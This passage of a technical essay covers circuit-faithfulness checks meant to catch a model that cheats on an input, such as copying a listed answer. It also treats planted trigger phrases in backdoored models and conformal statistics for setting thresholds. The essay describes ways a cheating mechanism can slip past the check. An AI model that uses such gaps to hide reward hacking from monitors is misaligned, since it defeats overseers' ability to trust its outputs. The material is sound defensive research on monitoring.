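The circuit found on the mixture of addition and entity-binding tasks works about as well on each task as a circuit found for that task alone, or slightly better. Of its connections, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism on a trusted set. If the model used copying on half the trusted sums, the search could well return a circuit that both adds and copies, and later inputs on which the model copies would pass the check.

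One way to test for contamination is to divide the references by the suspected feature. If x* passes with references that contain a marking file and fails with references that don't, contamination probably explains the pass. If the tester doesn't know which feature to suspect, they can sort the references by gap and read the ones with the smallest gaps.

Rai and colleagues test the trusted set itself by measuring how much each connection contributes on each example, grouping examples with similar patterns, and searching for a separate circuit in each group. If the circuit from one group does badly on another, the model may be using different mechanisms for the two groups. They sensibly treat the groups as hypotheses, since circuits often fail to transfer fully between sets of honest examples too. They compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences about two people and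 about three. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Someone still has to read the examples in an odd group to learn whether they involve cheating.

### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers even before the removal, while the others attend to names in different ways.

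Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout had produced the backups. McGrath and colleagues then found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They replaced one layer's output at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, using activations from 15 other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models of different sizes and families also compensate for the loss of single heads, though again incompletely. A backup will therefore often leave some gap, but the gap may be small enough to pass the check.

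A backup can mask the loss of the original mechanism only if the check leaves the backup intact, as in Redwood Research's example. The IOI circuit includes the eight backup heads, and when Wang and colleagues tested that circuit, they also left the MLP layers in place. Those layers could mask the loss too, since McGrath and colleagues found that at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers. A weaker circuit search may make the check safer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that patching heads one at a time understates the importance of backups, so such a search may leave them outside the circuit, and the check would then replace them.

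Freezing can reveal whether a backup took over. The tester saves the activations of the suspected backup from the unmodified run on x*, then holds it at those values during the ablated run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* defines the repair carried by a component u after the removal of a set S as

repair(u | S) = margin(S removed) − margin(S removed, u frozen).

In that paper's IOI test, removing the three main name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing those backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The paper's method selected eight heads without using information about which heads were backups, and freezing those eight lowered the margin by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with an uncertainty of 0.37.

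Suppose that on x*, a copying head outside the circuit contributes 5 to the margin in favour of "82" and an adding head inside the circuit contributes 1. When the ablation removes the 5, the adding head's contribution rises to 6, so the margin stays at 6 and the gap is zero. With the adding head frozen at 1, the margin falls to 1 and the gap is 5. But freezing can miss an outside component that works by changing where a circuit head attends, because the frozen head keeps the effect of that change. The tester should therefore compare the frozen run with the ordinary one rather than rely on either alone.

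Another test reverses the check by replacing the circuit and keeping everything else. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes the ordinary run as testing whether the circuit is sufficient and the reversed run as testing whether it is necessary. If the model still outputs "82" without the addition circuit, another route can produce the answer. That route may be a backup that was inactive in the original run, so the reversed run needs freezing too.

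A model may also use two mechanisms at once, either of which would be enough on its own. Wang and colleagues point out that a circuit containing only one of them would still be faithful. Their completeness test removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model, and requires the two to remain similar for every choice of K. The IOI circuit did well when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out some of what the model can use.

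### A mechanism inside the circuit

References affect only the parts outside the circuit. If an unintended mechanism runs entirely inside the circuit, and the parts outside make no difference on x*, then C(x*, r) equals M(x*) for every r, so better references can't create a gap between the two.

Models with planted triggers are close to this case. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models in which a trigger phrase switches the output language. It compares the heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally handle the language, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The values range from 0.18 to 0.43. If the two sets are the same size, about 30% to 60% of the trigger heads are also language heads. The other trigger heads could lie outside a language circuit, so ablating that circuit might still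 disrupt the trigger but would miss a large part of the mechanism.

Checking smaller units than whole attention heads can help. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Attention heads in the early layers combine the tokens into a signal, which in the middle layers lies along a direction orthogonal to the one that normally represents language. A check that kept only the normal language direction and replaced the rest of each activation could therefore remove the trigger signal, while a check that kept whole heads would preserve it.

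The size of the units also matters for the IOI prompts. The circuits for the standard and DoubleIO formats contain the same heads and share 92% of their connections. A check that kept those heads whole at every position would also have kept the signal from the second "Mary". The circuit's margin would then probably have fallen along with the model's, so the gap between them would have been smaller and would not have shown that the three-step algorithm was incomplete.

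When the circuit itself is suspect, the tester has to change its input. In the running example, we can edit the marking file so that it lists "99" for 37 + 45. If the unmodified model now answers "99", it was copying the listed answer. Causal scrubbing's restricted swap applies the same idea inside the network. If the circuit only adds, its activations should depend only on the two numbers, so replacing the original activations with those from the edited prompt should not change the answer.

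An edit needs a control, because any change to the text may disturb the model. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the indirect object, the logit difference fell to 1.23. As a control, they added a sentence that repeated the subject instead, and the logit difference was 3.64, slightly above its usual value. The extra sentence alone therefore could not explain the fall. For the marking file, a suitable control would change the answer listed for a different sum and leave the entry for 37 + 45 alone.

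## Which reference inputs to draw from

Spurious and masked failures require opposite changes to the references. A sum written in German fails the test, even though the model actually computes it, because the references are too unlike it. A copied answer can pass because the references contain the same instruction to copy. Good references should therefore resemble x* in some respects, such as language, and differ from it in others, such as whether they contain that instruction.

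Suppose x* is a German word problem that requires computing 37 + 45 and comes with a marking file. The trusted set contains only short English sums with no marking files. The tester has six options.

| References | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trusted set | "21 + 17 =" | Free, assumed clean, leaves nothing to tune | Puts an English signal into a German text |
| Matched trusted inputs | "28 + 36 =", which also carries a ten | Fewer mismatches at little cost | Can't match what the trusted set lacks, such as German |
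| Edited copy of x* | x* with the file's entries replaced | Language, template and positions all agree | Tests only the cause the tester thought of |
| Nearest neighbours | Inputs with activations close to those on x* | Nobody has to name the features | May share the unintended mechanism |
| New vetted inputs | German word problems written without a file | Supplies the missing kind of text | Writing and vetting take work |
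| No test | None | Avoids a misleading verdict | Leaves x* unexamined |

### Match the background, not the suspect

The references should share the background features of x* but lack the suspect feature. Background features are those the hypothesis allows the rest of the network to use, such as language or length here. The suspect feature is the one that may have produced the output in an unintended way, which here is the marking file.

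A small example tests this rule. Suppose the model's margin in favour of "82" is

margin = 6L + 3F.

L is 1 if a component outside the circuit supplies the right language signal, which the adding heads need to find the numbers, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if another outside component sends a signal to copy from the file, which heads in the circuit act on. An honest model ignores the file, so its margin is 6, while a copying model's margin is 9. The check replaces L and F and allows a gap of 1 in either direction.

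| References | Honest model (margin 6) | Copying model (margin 9) |
|---|---|---|
| English, no copy signal | 0, fail (wrong) | 0, fail (right) |
| German, no copy signal | 6, pass (right) | 6, fail (right) |
| English, copy signal | 3, fail (wrong) | 3, fail (right) |
| German, copy signal | 9, fail (wrong) | 9, pass (wrong) |

Only the references that match the language and lack the copy signal give two correct verdicts.

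The reference's answer also needs to differ from that of x*. "50 + 32 =" resembles x* in difficulty, but its answer is also 82, so any component outside the circuit that carries the answer would still supply "82". "28 + 36 =" avoids this because its answer is 64. It still matches x* in carrying a ten, which is acceptable only if the hypothesis allows components outside the circuit to compute the carry. If the circuit is supposed to compute it, the references should include sums with and without a carry.

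Matching on more features isn't always safer, because together they may predict the suspected feature. If most German prompts in a pool come from one exam that includes a marking file, matching on German mostly selects prompts that also have the file. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show how easily other features can stand in for a missing one. They retrained an income classifier to remove its measured dependence on sex, and it still made the same predictions as before on 98.5% of the data.

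The rule also fails if the unintended mechanism depends on something the tester treated as background. If someone had trained the model to answer "82" to any German problem, German references would preserve that trigger and x* would pass. Running the check with both English and German references gives some protection. If an input fails with the English references but passes with the German ones, the model's answer depends on something that accompanies the language, and a person can investigate whether that dependence is legitimate.

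### Testing whether a feature is background

A tester can sometimes find out whether the model treats two kinds of input alike. In the token-copying study, Bayat Makou and colleagues found different-looking circuits for rare and common tokens, but the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. So token frequency looks like background for this task, at least at the level of whole components.

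They also checked that their tests could find a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which a cue selects one of two rules, either copying a token from earlier in the prompt or ignoring the prompt and answering from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference in those models.

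For the German problem, the tester could find one circuit on honest German sums and another on honest English ones, then run each on the other language. If both transfer well, the addition itself probably doesn't depend on the language. Components outside the circuit that detect the language may still need reference inputs in the same language.

### Edited copies of x*

A reference input can be an edited copy of the new input, with as little changed as possible. For example, the tester could replace the file's entry for 37 + 45 with unrelated text of the same length, so that later positions still line up. A gap in the results would then suggest that the file made the difference.

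This edit leaves 37 and 45 in place, so an outside component that adds the numbers still supplies "82". A pass suggests that the file had no influence through the outside components, but it does not show that the circuit can do the arithmetic alone. Also changing the sum to 28 + 36 tests both claims, but a gap could then mean that either one is false.

An edited copy can't reveal a cause that remains in both texts. If the answer also appears in a footnote the tester missed, the replacements will preserve the footnote's influence. When the tester already suspects a particular cause, it takes less work to run the unmodified model on the edited copy first, as in the earlier test that changed the file's entry to "99". The patched run can then help locate the route.

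### Nearest neighbours in activation space

In nearest-neighbour matching, the tester runs a large pool of inputs through the model and keeps those whose activations are closest to the activations on x*. This seems to avoid the need to list features, but if the model copied on x*, the activations on x* contain the copy signal, so the closest inputs will tend to be others on which it copied.

In the invented grading network, the long answer with a shortcut, x*, has A = 0.9, K = 4 and H = 0.675, and its score is 0.9. Suppose the pool holds two other long answers, a clean one with K = 4.4 and H = 0, and one with the shortcut, with K = 3.9 and H = 0.7. Their distances from x* in K and H are 0.78 and 0.10, so the method selects the answer with the shortcut. The patched score is 0.9 / 3.9 + 0.7 = 0.93, and x* passes. With the clean answer, the patched score would have been 0.9 / 4.4 + 0 = 0.20,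 and x* would have clearly failed.

A larger pool makes this worse. If the replacement activations are within a distance ε of the originals, and later layers change the output by at most λ per unit of distance, then

gap ≤ λ × ε.

With enough inputs to choose from, ε can become so small that x* passes no matter what produced its output. Vetting the pool first removes most of this risk, because the nearest clean input can match x* on length but not on the shortcut.

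The distance may also reflect a few extreme activation values rather than how similar the inputs are. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lies along a single direction, because a few tokens have extremely large values. Leaving out the first token reduces that direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share is still 99.7%. Distances between Qwen activations would therefore mostly reflect this direction unless the tester removed it first.

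### Marginal and conditional replacement

Researchers have had much the same dispute about feature attribution, which scores each feature of an input for its contribution to a prediction. Many attribution methods keep some features, replace the rest and record how the output changes. Marginal replacement draws the new values from the data regardless of the kept features, while conditional replacement draws them from data points that match the kept features. For components, resampling from the whole trusted set is marginal replacement, and choosing references whose circuit activations resemble those on x* is a form of conditional replacement.

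*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal replacement with a two-feature example. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and in the data both features are 0 or both are 1, equally often. On the input (1, 1) the output is 1, which is 0.5 above average. Shapley values divide this difference between the features by averaging each feature's contribution over every order of adding them. Under conditional replacement each feature gets 0.25, although the model never uses x₂. Under marginal replacement x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

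The same example produces a masked failure in the circuit check. If the proposed circuit is x₂ and the check replaces x₁, conditional replacement always draws x₁ = 1, so the output stays the same and the wrong circuit passes. Marginal replacement draws x₁ = 0 half the time, which exposes the error. Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output, so a test should fix the kept inputs without changing the distribution of the others.

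Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object that marginal replacement creates inputs the model never learned to handle. If the features include sex and pregnancy, for example, the model has to make predictions about pregnant men. In one simulation, they trained random forests on an outcome that depended only on x₁, which was strongly correlated with x₂. The forests ignored x₂ fairly well near the data but responded to it elsewhere, so shuffling x₂ made it look important. The forests' responses to x₂ away from the data are real, but they explain little about predictions on ordinary inputs.

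Frye and colleagues found similar errors when explaining an outlier detector. Each ordinary data point had 20 features, either all near 0 or all near 1. In outliers, the first five features were near the opposite value from the rest. The detector was perfectly accurate, but marginal replacement failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases with little noise and two thirds of cases with the most noise. Mixing features from different points had itself created outliers. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

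The experiments by Janzing and colleagues could not have revealed this problem because they used linear functions. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model fitted by least squares, the importance of a shuffled feature depends only on its coefficient and its own spread, so correlation with other features does not distort it.

For the circuit check, both sides are partly right, because full conditioning can restore the mechanism under test, while sampling without conditioning can break a genuine computation. The matching rule takes an intermediate position by conditioning only on the background. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes another by counting a feature's effects on other features as part of its contribution, which requires knowing how the features cause one another.

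The dispute is still active. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) convert every feature to a normal distribution, predict each feature from the others, and shuffle only the prediction errors. The conversion keeps the new values within the range of the data.

A similar replacement for components would keep the part of an activation that the background predicts and take the rest from a reference. In the earlier three-number example, the average over German texts was (−1, 5, 0) and the English reference deviated from its own average by (0, 0, −0.8). The combined replacement is (−1, 5, −0.8), which preserves the German signal. The tester needs clean German texts to estimate the German average, because otherwise that average may include the copy signal. The method of Borgonovo and colleagues stays within the observed range,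 which can also be a drawback. If the trusted length factors run from 0.9 to 1.1, the method can never supply the factor of 4 that a long answer needs.

### When no reference fits

For model parts that the hypothesis covers, causal scrubbing swaps in activations only from inputs that share the feature the hypothesis assigns to that part. If a head is supposed to detect whether a sum carries a ten, its activation on 37 + 45 can be replaced with its activation on 28 + 36, which also carries, but not with the one on 21 + 17, which doesn't. Everything else about the input can change, so the swap tests whether the head contributes anything beyond that feature.

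Redwood Research's causal scrubbing requires the two inputs to agree exactly, so if a head is supposed to encode a continuous quantity, the method can't use an input with a nearly equal value. Redwood has tried a more general version in which the hypothesis gives some swaps more weight than others, but reports unresolved conceptual problems. Exact matches can also be too rare. Redwood's example is a web text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234.

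The published algorithm draws from all inputs in the dataset that agree with the current one, including the current one. If x* is in the dataset and nothing else matches, the algorithm replaces x* with itself. The output stays the same, so the hypothesis appears to pass without having been tested. If x* is not in the dataset, there may be no matching input to draw. The tester should therefore count the distinct matching references before running the check.

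If the reference set has no inputs like the new one, someone may be able to write them. Writing German word problems that have no marking file is safer than collecting existing problems that the model answered correctly, because a model can also answer correctly by copying. The circuit check can't vet the existing problems either, because its result depends on already having clean references.

Sometimes no suitable reference input can exist. If x* asks the model to proofread a marking file, any reference with the same task must also include the file. The tester could still edit one entry in the file to test a narrower claim, but should not run the general test and should record x* as untested. These inputs then need another method or a human reviewer, because otherwise a model's behavior could go unchecked whenever its input was unusual enough.

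### One reference or several

The procedure for x* takes all replacements in a run from one reference, but different components' activations could instead come from different references. Redwood Research illustrates the choice with four irrelevant activations, two feeding into one important part of the network and two into another. A researcher could use one reference for all four, one for each pair, or a separate one for each.

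By default, causal scrubbing uses the same reference input for all the irrelevant inputs to a part of the model. If each irrelevant input had its own reference, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the diagram of the model, since an attention layer can appear as one input or as one input per head. Redwood Research, which developed the method, also wants the inputs to each part to keep some of their usual correlations, although it is unsure which ones matter.

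Drawing a separate reference input for each component can make a false hypothesis look better. Suppose two components outside the hypothesis each add 1 or −1 to the output at random, always with the same sign, and their contributions only interfere with the right answer. With one shared reference, their sum is 2 or −2 and adds 4 to the average squared error. With separate references, the sum is 0 half the time and adds 2. The scrubbed model is more accurate with separate references because they remove a correlation that the real model has.

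A single reference input is the better default for x*, because the basic claim is that the parts outside the circuit, taken together, don't matter. The causal argument for marginal replacement also supports this, since Janzing and colleagues draw all the replaced features from their natural joint distribution.

Using several references together makes sense when the hypothesis explicitly treats groups of components as independent, or when no single input matches x* in every relevant way. For example, one reference might supply the activations for German text and another those for a long table. The resulting combination may never occur naturally, so the tester should first try the same arrangement on benign inputs.

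### Restricted resampling in sparse autoencoders

Delisle and Tan measured how much the choice of replacement values can matter in a related setting. They replaced the activation of one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and ranked the features by how much the language model's loss rose. The replacement values came from the same feature on other articles, under one of three rules:

- Marginal resampling replaces the activation at every token with a random draw, which may be zero.
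- Support-preserving resampling leaves zeros alone and replaces positive activations with other positive ones.
- Position-stratified resampling also requires the positive value to come from a similar position in the text, such as tokens 4 to 7.

They then trained more autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. A top-50 feature counted as shared with another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The table gives the average percentage of the top 50 that were shared, with the rate for all tested features as a baseline.

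| Model | Marginal | Support-preserving | Position-stratified | All tested features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 46.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 65.7 |

In GPT-2, only 2 of the 50 features selected by marginal resampling reappeared on average in another autoencoder, compared with more than 43 for position-stratified resampling. The difference comes from the single direction that dominates GPT-2's activations. Each autoencoder rebuilds this direction from a different group of features, whose other effects cancel. An average GPT-2 feature is active on only about 2% of tokens, so a marginal draw usually switches an active feature off. This breaks the cancellation and makes the feature look important. Replacing the feature's activation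 with another positive value probably preserves more of the cancellation. Removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoders raised the share of features that reappeared under marginal resampling to 77.5%.

These percentages measure whether a ranking finds similar features each time, not whether it is correct, so a method with a consistent bias could also score well. The results still show that an ablation using an unrestricted draw can measure damage from the replacement itself, and that matching on position sometimes helps.

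Support-preserving resampling could be the wrong choice for the check on x*. If a copy feature is zero on every trusted input and positive on x*, the check should be able to set it to zero. Requiring a positive replacement would match on the feature under suspicion and keep the copy signal. Matching on position is usually safer because position is more often background.

### Certifying a circuit over a range of replacements

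All the options so far test a finite number of references. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit's output stays close to the model's for every replacement in a continuous range. In the notation used for x*, the requirement is

|C(x*, r) − M(x*)| ≤ δ for every r in a region Z.

Z could contain every image within a small distance of a given one, and δ is the largest gap allowed. The proof of the bound uses two joined copies of the network. One runs on r and supplies the activations outside the circuit, while the other runs the circuit on x*. A program for verifying neural networks then computes limits on the output over all of Z.

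They tested this on small image classifiers. A greedy search removed components one at a time as long as the circuit still met its requirement, which was either a small gap (under zero or mean ablation) or the certified bound. The table shows how often the resulting circuits satisfied the bound over the whole range and how long the certified search took.

| Image dataset | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Certified search | Time for certified search |
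|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 5,409 seconds |
| MNIST (digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 715 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 2,907 seconds |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 176 seconds |

The searches with zero or mean ablation took less than half a second on average. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others, so the drawback of certification was almost entirely the extra computing time. Checking one fixed circuit on one x* would take much less computation than a search, which needs a new proof for each attempted removal. But Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification methods can't handle state-of-the-art models.

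A certificate would reduce the risk from contaminated references. If Z contains one clean reference that removes the copy signal and produces a large gap, x* can't be certified, however many contaminated references Z also contains. But one unsuitable replacement is also enough to prevent certification, which makes spurious failures more likely. The tester still has to choose Z, and a region built around short English sums would contain no German text.

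## Setting the threshold and reading the result

Each run on x* with the chosen references gives a gap, and the tester has to decide how large a gap counts as a failure. This threshold has to come from honest inputs that the tester has put through the same check as x*, because no fixed number works for every choice of references. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired IOI inputs with any reference from the same task, three quarters of the KL gaps were above 4.01. With matched references, 99% were below 2.49. A gap of 3 would therefore be in the lowest quarter with unmatched references but in the highest 1% with matched ones.

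### The procedure in order

1. Divide the trusted inputs into three groups: one for finding the circuit, one to supply references, and one to hold out.
2. Before looking at x*, fix the replacement, the measure of the gap, the way to summarise it over many draws, and an acceptable rate of false alarms.
3. Run the check on every held-out input with many references, and reduce each input's gaps to one number.
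4. Do the same for x*, choosing its references by the same rule.
5. Find where the number for x* falls among the held-out numbers.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with matched references, and run the two kinds of control input described below.

With 500 trusted sums, for example, 300 could go to the circuit search and 101 to the references, leaving 99 to hold out. Using the same inputs twice would distort the comparison. A circuit search keeps the components that matter for the inputs it is run on, so gaps on those inputs tend to be smaller than on new honest ones, and an honest x* would look worse than it should when compared with them. If a held-out input also served as a reference, one of its draws would replace its activations with themselves and give a gap of zero.

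A tester with few trusted inputs can use each of them for both fitting and scoring. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes dividing the data into, for example, ten parts, fitting the detector on nine and scoring the tenth, and repeating this until every part has been scored. For the circuit check, this requires ten circuit searches, and the guarantee described below holds only approximately.

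Step 2 requires the tester to fix every setting in advance, including the replacement. If a choice has to depend on the results, the comparison must account for it. To estimate how large an effect chance alone could produce, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats the whole selection process each time. Similarly, in the circuit check, a tester who keeps the largest of four summaries for x* should keep the largest of the four for every held-out input.

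### One number from many gaps

Suppose the tester runs two inputs with 100 references each. Input A has a gap of 0.2 with 95 of them and a gap of 5 with the other five. Input B has a gap of 0.44 with all 100.

| Summary | Input A | Input B | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.44 | 0.44 | Whether a few references cause most of it |
| 99th percentile | 5 | 0.44 | That most references may cause no trouble |
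| Share of gaps above 1 | 5% | 0% | How large the gaps are on either side of the mark |

The mean is a reasonable default if the tester also looks at the spread. A high percentile suits someone who wants the output to be preserved under almost every reference, but a few disruptive references can determine its value. The held-out inputs are tested with the same references, so disruptive ones raise their percentiles too. This limits false alarms but also makes x* harder to distinguish from the held-out inputs.

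*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures the stability of circuits found by automated searches. It reports the variance of a circuit's error alongside the mean, and separates changes caused by drawing new data from changes caused by designing the counterfactual inputs differently. A tester can do something similar by repeating the check with a new draw from the same reference pool, then with a pool built by another rule. If only the new rule changes the verdict, more draws from the old pool won't show which verdict is right.

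### The conformal p-value

The position of x* among n held-out inputs gives a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of held-out gaps at least as large as that of x*) / (n + 1).

Here, a gap is the summary number for one input, and n is the number of held-out inputs. If n = 99 and two held-out gaps are larger than the new input's gap, p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. Running each of the 99 inputs with 100 references produces 9,900 measurements, but n is still 99 because each input has only one gap.

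If x* is exchangeable with the 99 held-out inputs, meaning that any ordering of the 100 inputs was equally likely, its gap is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it ranks among the three largest, for example, is 3%. So a tester who fails every input with p at or below 0.05 will fail at most 5% of such inputs, whatever the model or circuit. The 1 in the formula counts x* itself and keeps p above zero. With 99 held-out inputs, p can't go below 0.01, and with 18 it can't get as low as 0.05.

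The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a check that returned random gaps would satisfy it while catching almost no anomalies. The choice of cut-off also depends on how serious missed anomalies and false alarms would be, and Keenan and colleagues likewise leave it to the user's tolerance for each.

The check is too lenient if the held-out group is contaminated. Suppose the model copied from a marking file on 5 of the 99 held-out sums, and those 5 have very large gaps. An x* with a slightly smaller gap than those 5 then gets a p-value of at least 0.06 and passes at the 0.05 level, even if the gaps on the other 94 sums are tiny.

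The false-alarm rate also depends on which inputs the tester happens to hold out. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets a tester might have drawn. A tester who collects 99 inputs and reuses them for months relies on one particular set. With a cut-off of 0.05, about one such set in twenty gives a true false-alarm rate above 9%. The paper offers corrected p-values that, with a probability the tester chooses, are valid for the set in use. These p-values are larger, so the check catches fewer anomalies.

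### Checking many inputs

When cheating is rare, as in the earlier example of 8 hacks in 1,000 outputs, a 5% false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) × target share,

then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this works for conformal p-values, again on average over held-out sets, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out inputs.

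The procedure needs far more held-out inputs than a single test does. With m = 1,000, a target share of 10% and 99 held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 outputs have that p-value. Flagging only 8 outputs requires their p-values to be at most 0.0008, which takes at least 1,249 held-out inputs.

When inputs arrive one after another, the p-values can also be used to detect that the held-out set has become outdated. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running product that starts at 1 and grows when small p-values accumulate. In one version, each new p-value multiplies the product by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three in a row raise it from 1 to 125. If the inputs remain exchangeable, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This bound also requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier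 ones, which a single fixed held-out set doesn't strictly ensure. An alarm could be caused by the model starting to cheat or merely by users starting to write in German.

### Why the guarantee fails on an unusual input

The check tests whether x* comes from the same distribution as the held-out inputs. If x* is a German word problem and the held-out inputs are short English sums, we already know it doesn't. A small p-value then confirms that x* is different, but the difference may have nothing to do with cheating.

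Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured how much a shift can matter in an ordinary prediction problem. They predicted the noise that aircraft wing sections make, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals did so 90.2% of the time on test data like the calibration data, but only 82.2% of the time when the researchers changed how often different wing sections appeared. A true value outside its interval corresponds to a false alarm in the circuit check, so the corresponding false-alarm rate rose from about 10% to 18%. The rate could be much higher for a kind of input that the trusted set doesn't contain at all, because this shift only changed the mix of familiar cases.

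### Weighted p-values

Tibshirani and colleagues repair the guarantee by giving each calibration input a weight. The weight w(x) is how common inputs like x are among the new inputs, divided by how common they are among the trusted ones. The weighted p-value is

p = (w* + sum of wᵢ over held-out inputs with gaps at least as large as that of x*) / (w* + sum of all wᵢ),

where w* is the weight of x*. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary formula.

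Suppose 1 in 11 trusted sums is German, but half of the new inputs are. The 99 held-out inputs then include 9 German and 90 English ones. Each German input gets a weight of (1/2) / (1/11) = 5.5, and each English input gets (1/2) / (10/11) = 0.55, so the held-out weights add up to 99. Suppose also that x* is German and that two held-out inputs have larger gaps than it does.

- Without weights, p = 3/100 = 0.03.
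- If both larger gaps are from English inputs, p = (5.5 + 1.1) / 104.5 = 0.063.
- If both are from German inputs, p = (5.5 + 11) / 104.5 = 0.158.

The larger German gaps get more weight because they show what is normal for inputs like x*. In the wing-section example, the true weights brought the intervals' coverage back to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between repetitions because a few heavily weighted inputs largely determined the result. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which is about 33 for these 99 held-out inputs.

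The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its outcome stays the same. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) shows how to let some features shift while testing whether the rest still behave as before. Its example is fraud detection with a reference set of normal transactions rebalanced by gender. In the circuit check, language and length may shift, and the test is whether the gap is normal for an honest input of that language and length. The same distinction between background and suspect features guides the choice of references.

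The weights must therefore depend only on background features. Testers usually have to estimate them, often by training a classifier to tell trusted inputs from new ones. If marking files appear only in the new inputs, the classifier will use that difference and give x* a very high weight. With w* = 50 and held-out weights that add up to 99, p can't fall below 50/149, or about 0.34, so x* would pass because it contains the suspect feature.

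### Why weighting needs overlap

Even with an infinite gap, the weighted p-value can't be smaller than w* / (w* + sum of all wᵢ). *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) examines this limit. For the German input with a weight of 5.5, the limit is 0.053, so no gap could make it fail at the 0.05 level. If all the new inputs were German, only the nine German held-out inputs would have any weight, and the limit would be 0.1.

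A standard way around the limit is to randomise the p-value. If all the new inputs are German and the gap on x* exceeds every German held-out gap, the randomised p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1, so the input fails at the 0.05 level half the time, purely by chance. Hennhöfer and Preisach prefer to fit a smooth curve to the weighted gaps and read the p-value from it. This avoids both the limit and the randomness but loses the exact guarantee, because the result depends on how well the curve describes gaps larger than any observed.

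Very large weights cause problems even when the two distributions are similar overall. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) gives an example in which a small share of the new inputs falls in a tiny region with little calibration data, so a few calibration inputs have an enormous influence on the threshold. Wang and Goel cap the weights while estimating them and compensate for the resulting error by aiming for slightly higher coverage.

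None of these methods helps if the trusted set has no German inputs. Computing the ratio for a German input would then require dividing by zero, and Hennhöfer and colleagues say that reweighting can't correct for regions the calibration data don't cover. The algorithm in *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) therefore selects the new inputs that have enough similar calibration data, applies the correction to those, and excludes the rest. In the circuit check, an excluded x* should get no verdict until someone supplies honest inputs like it.

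### Benign inputs with the same shift

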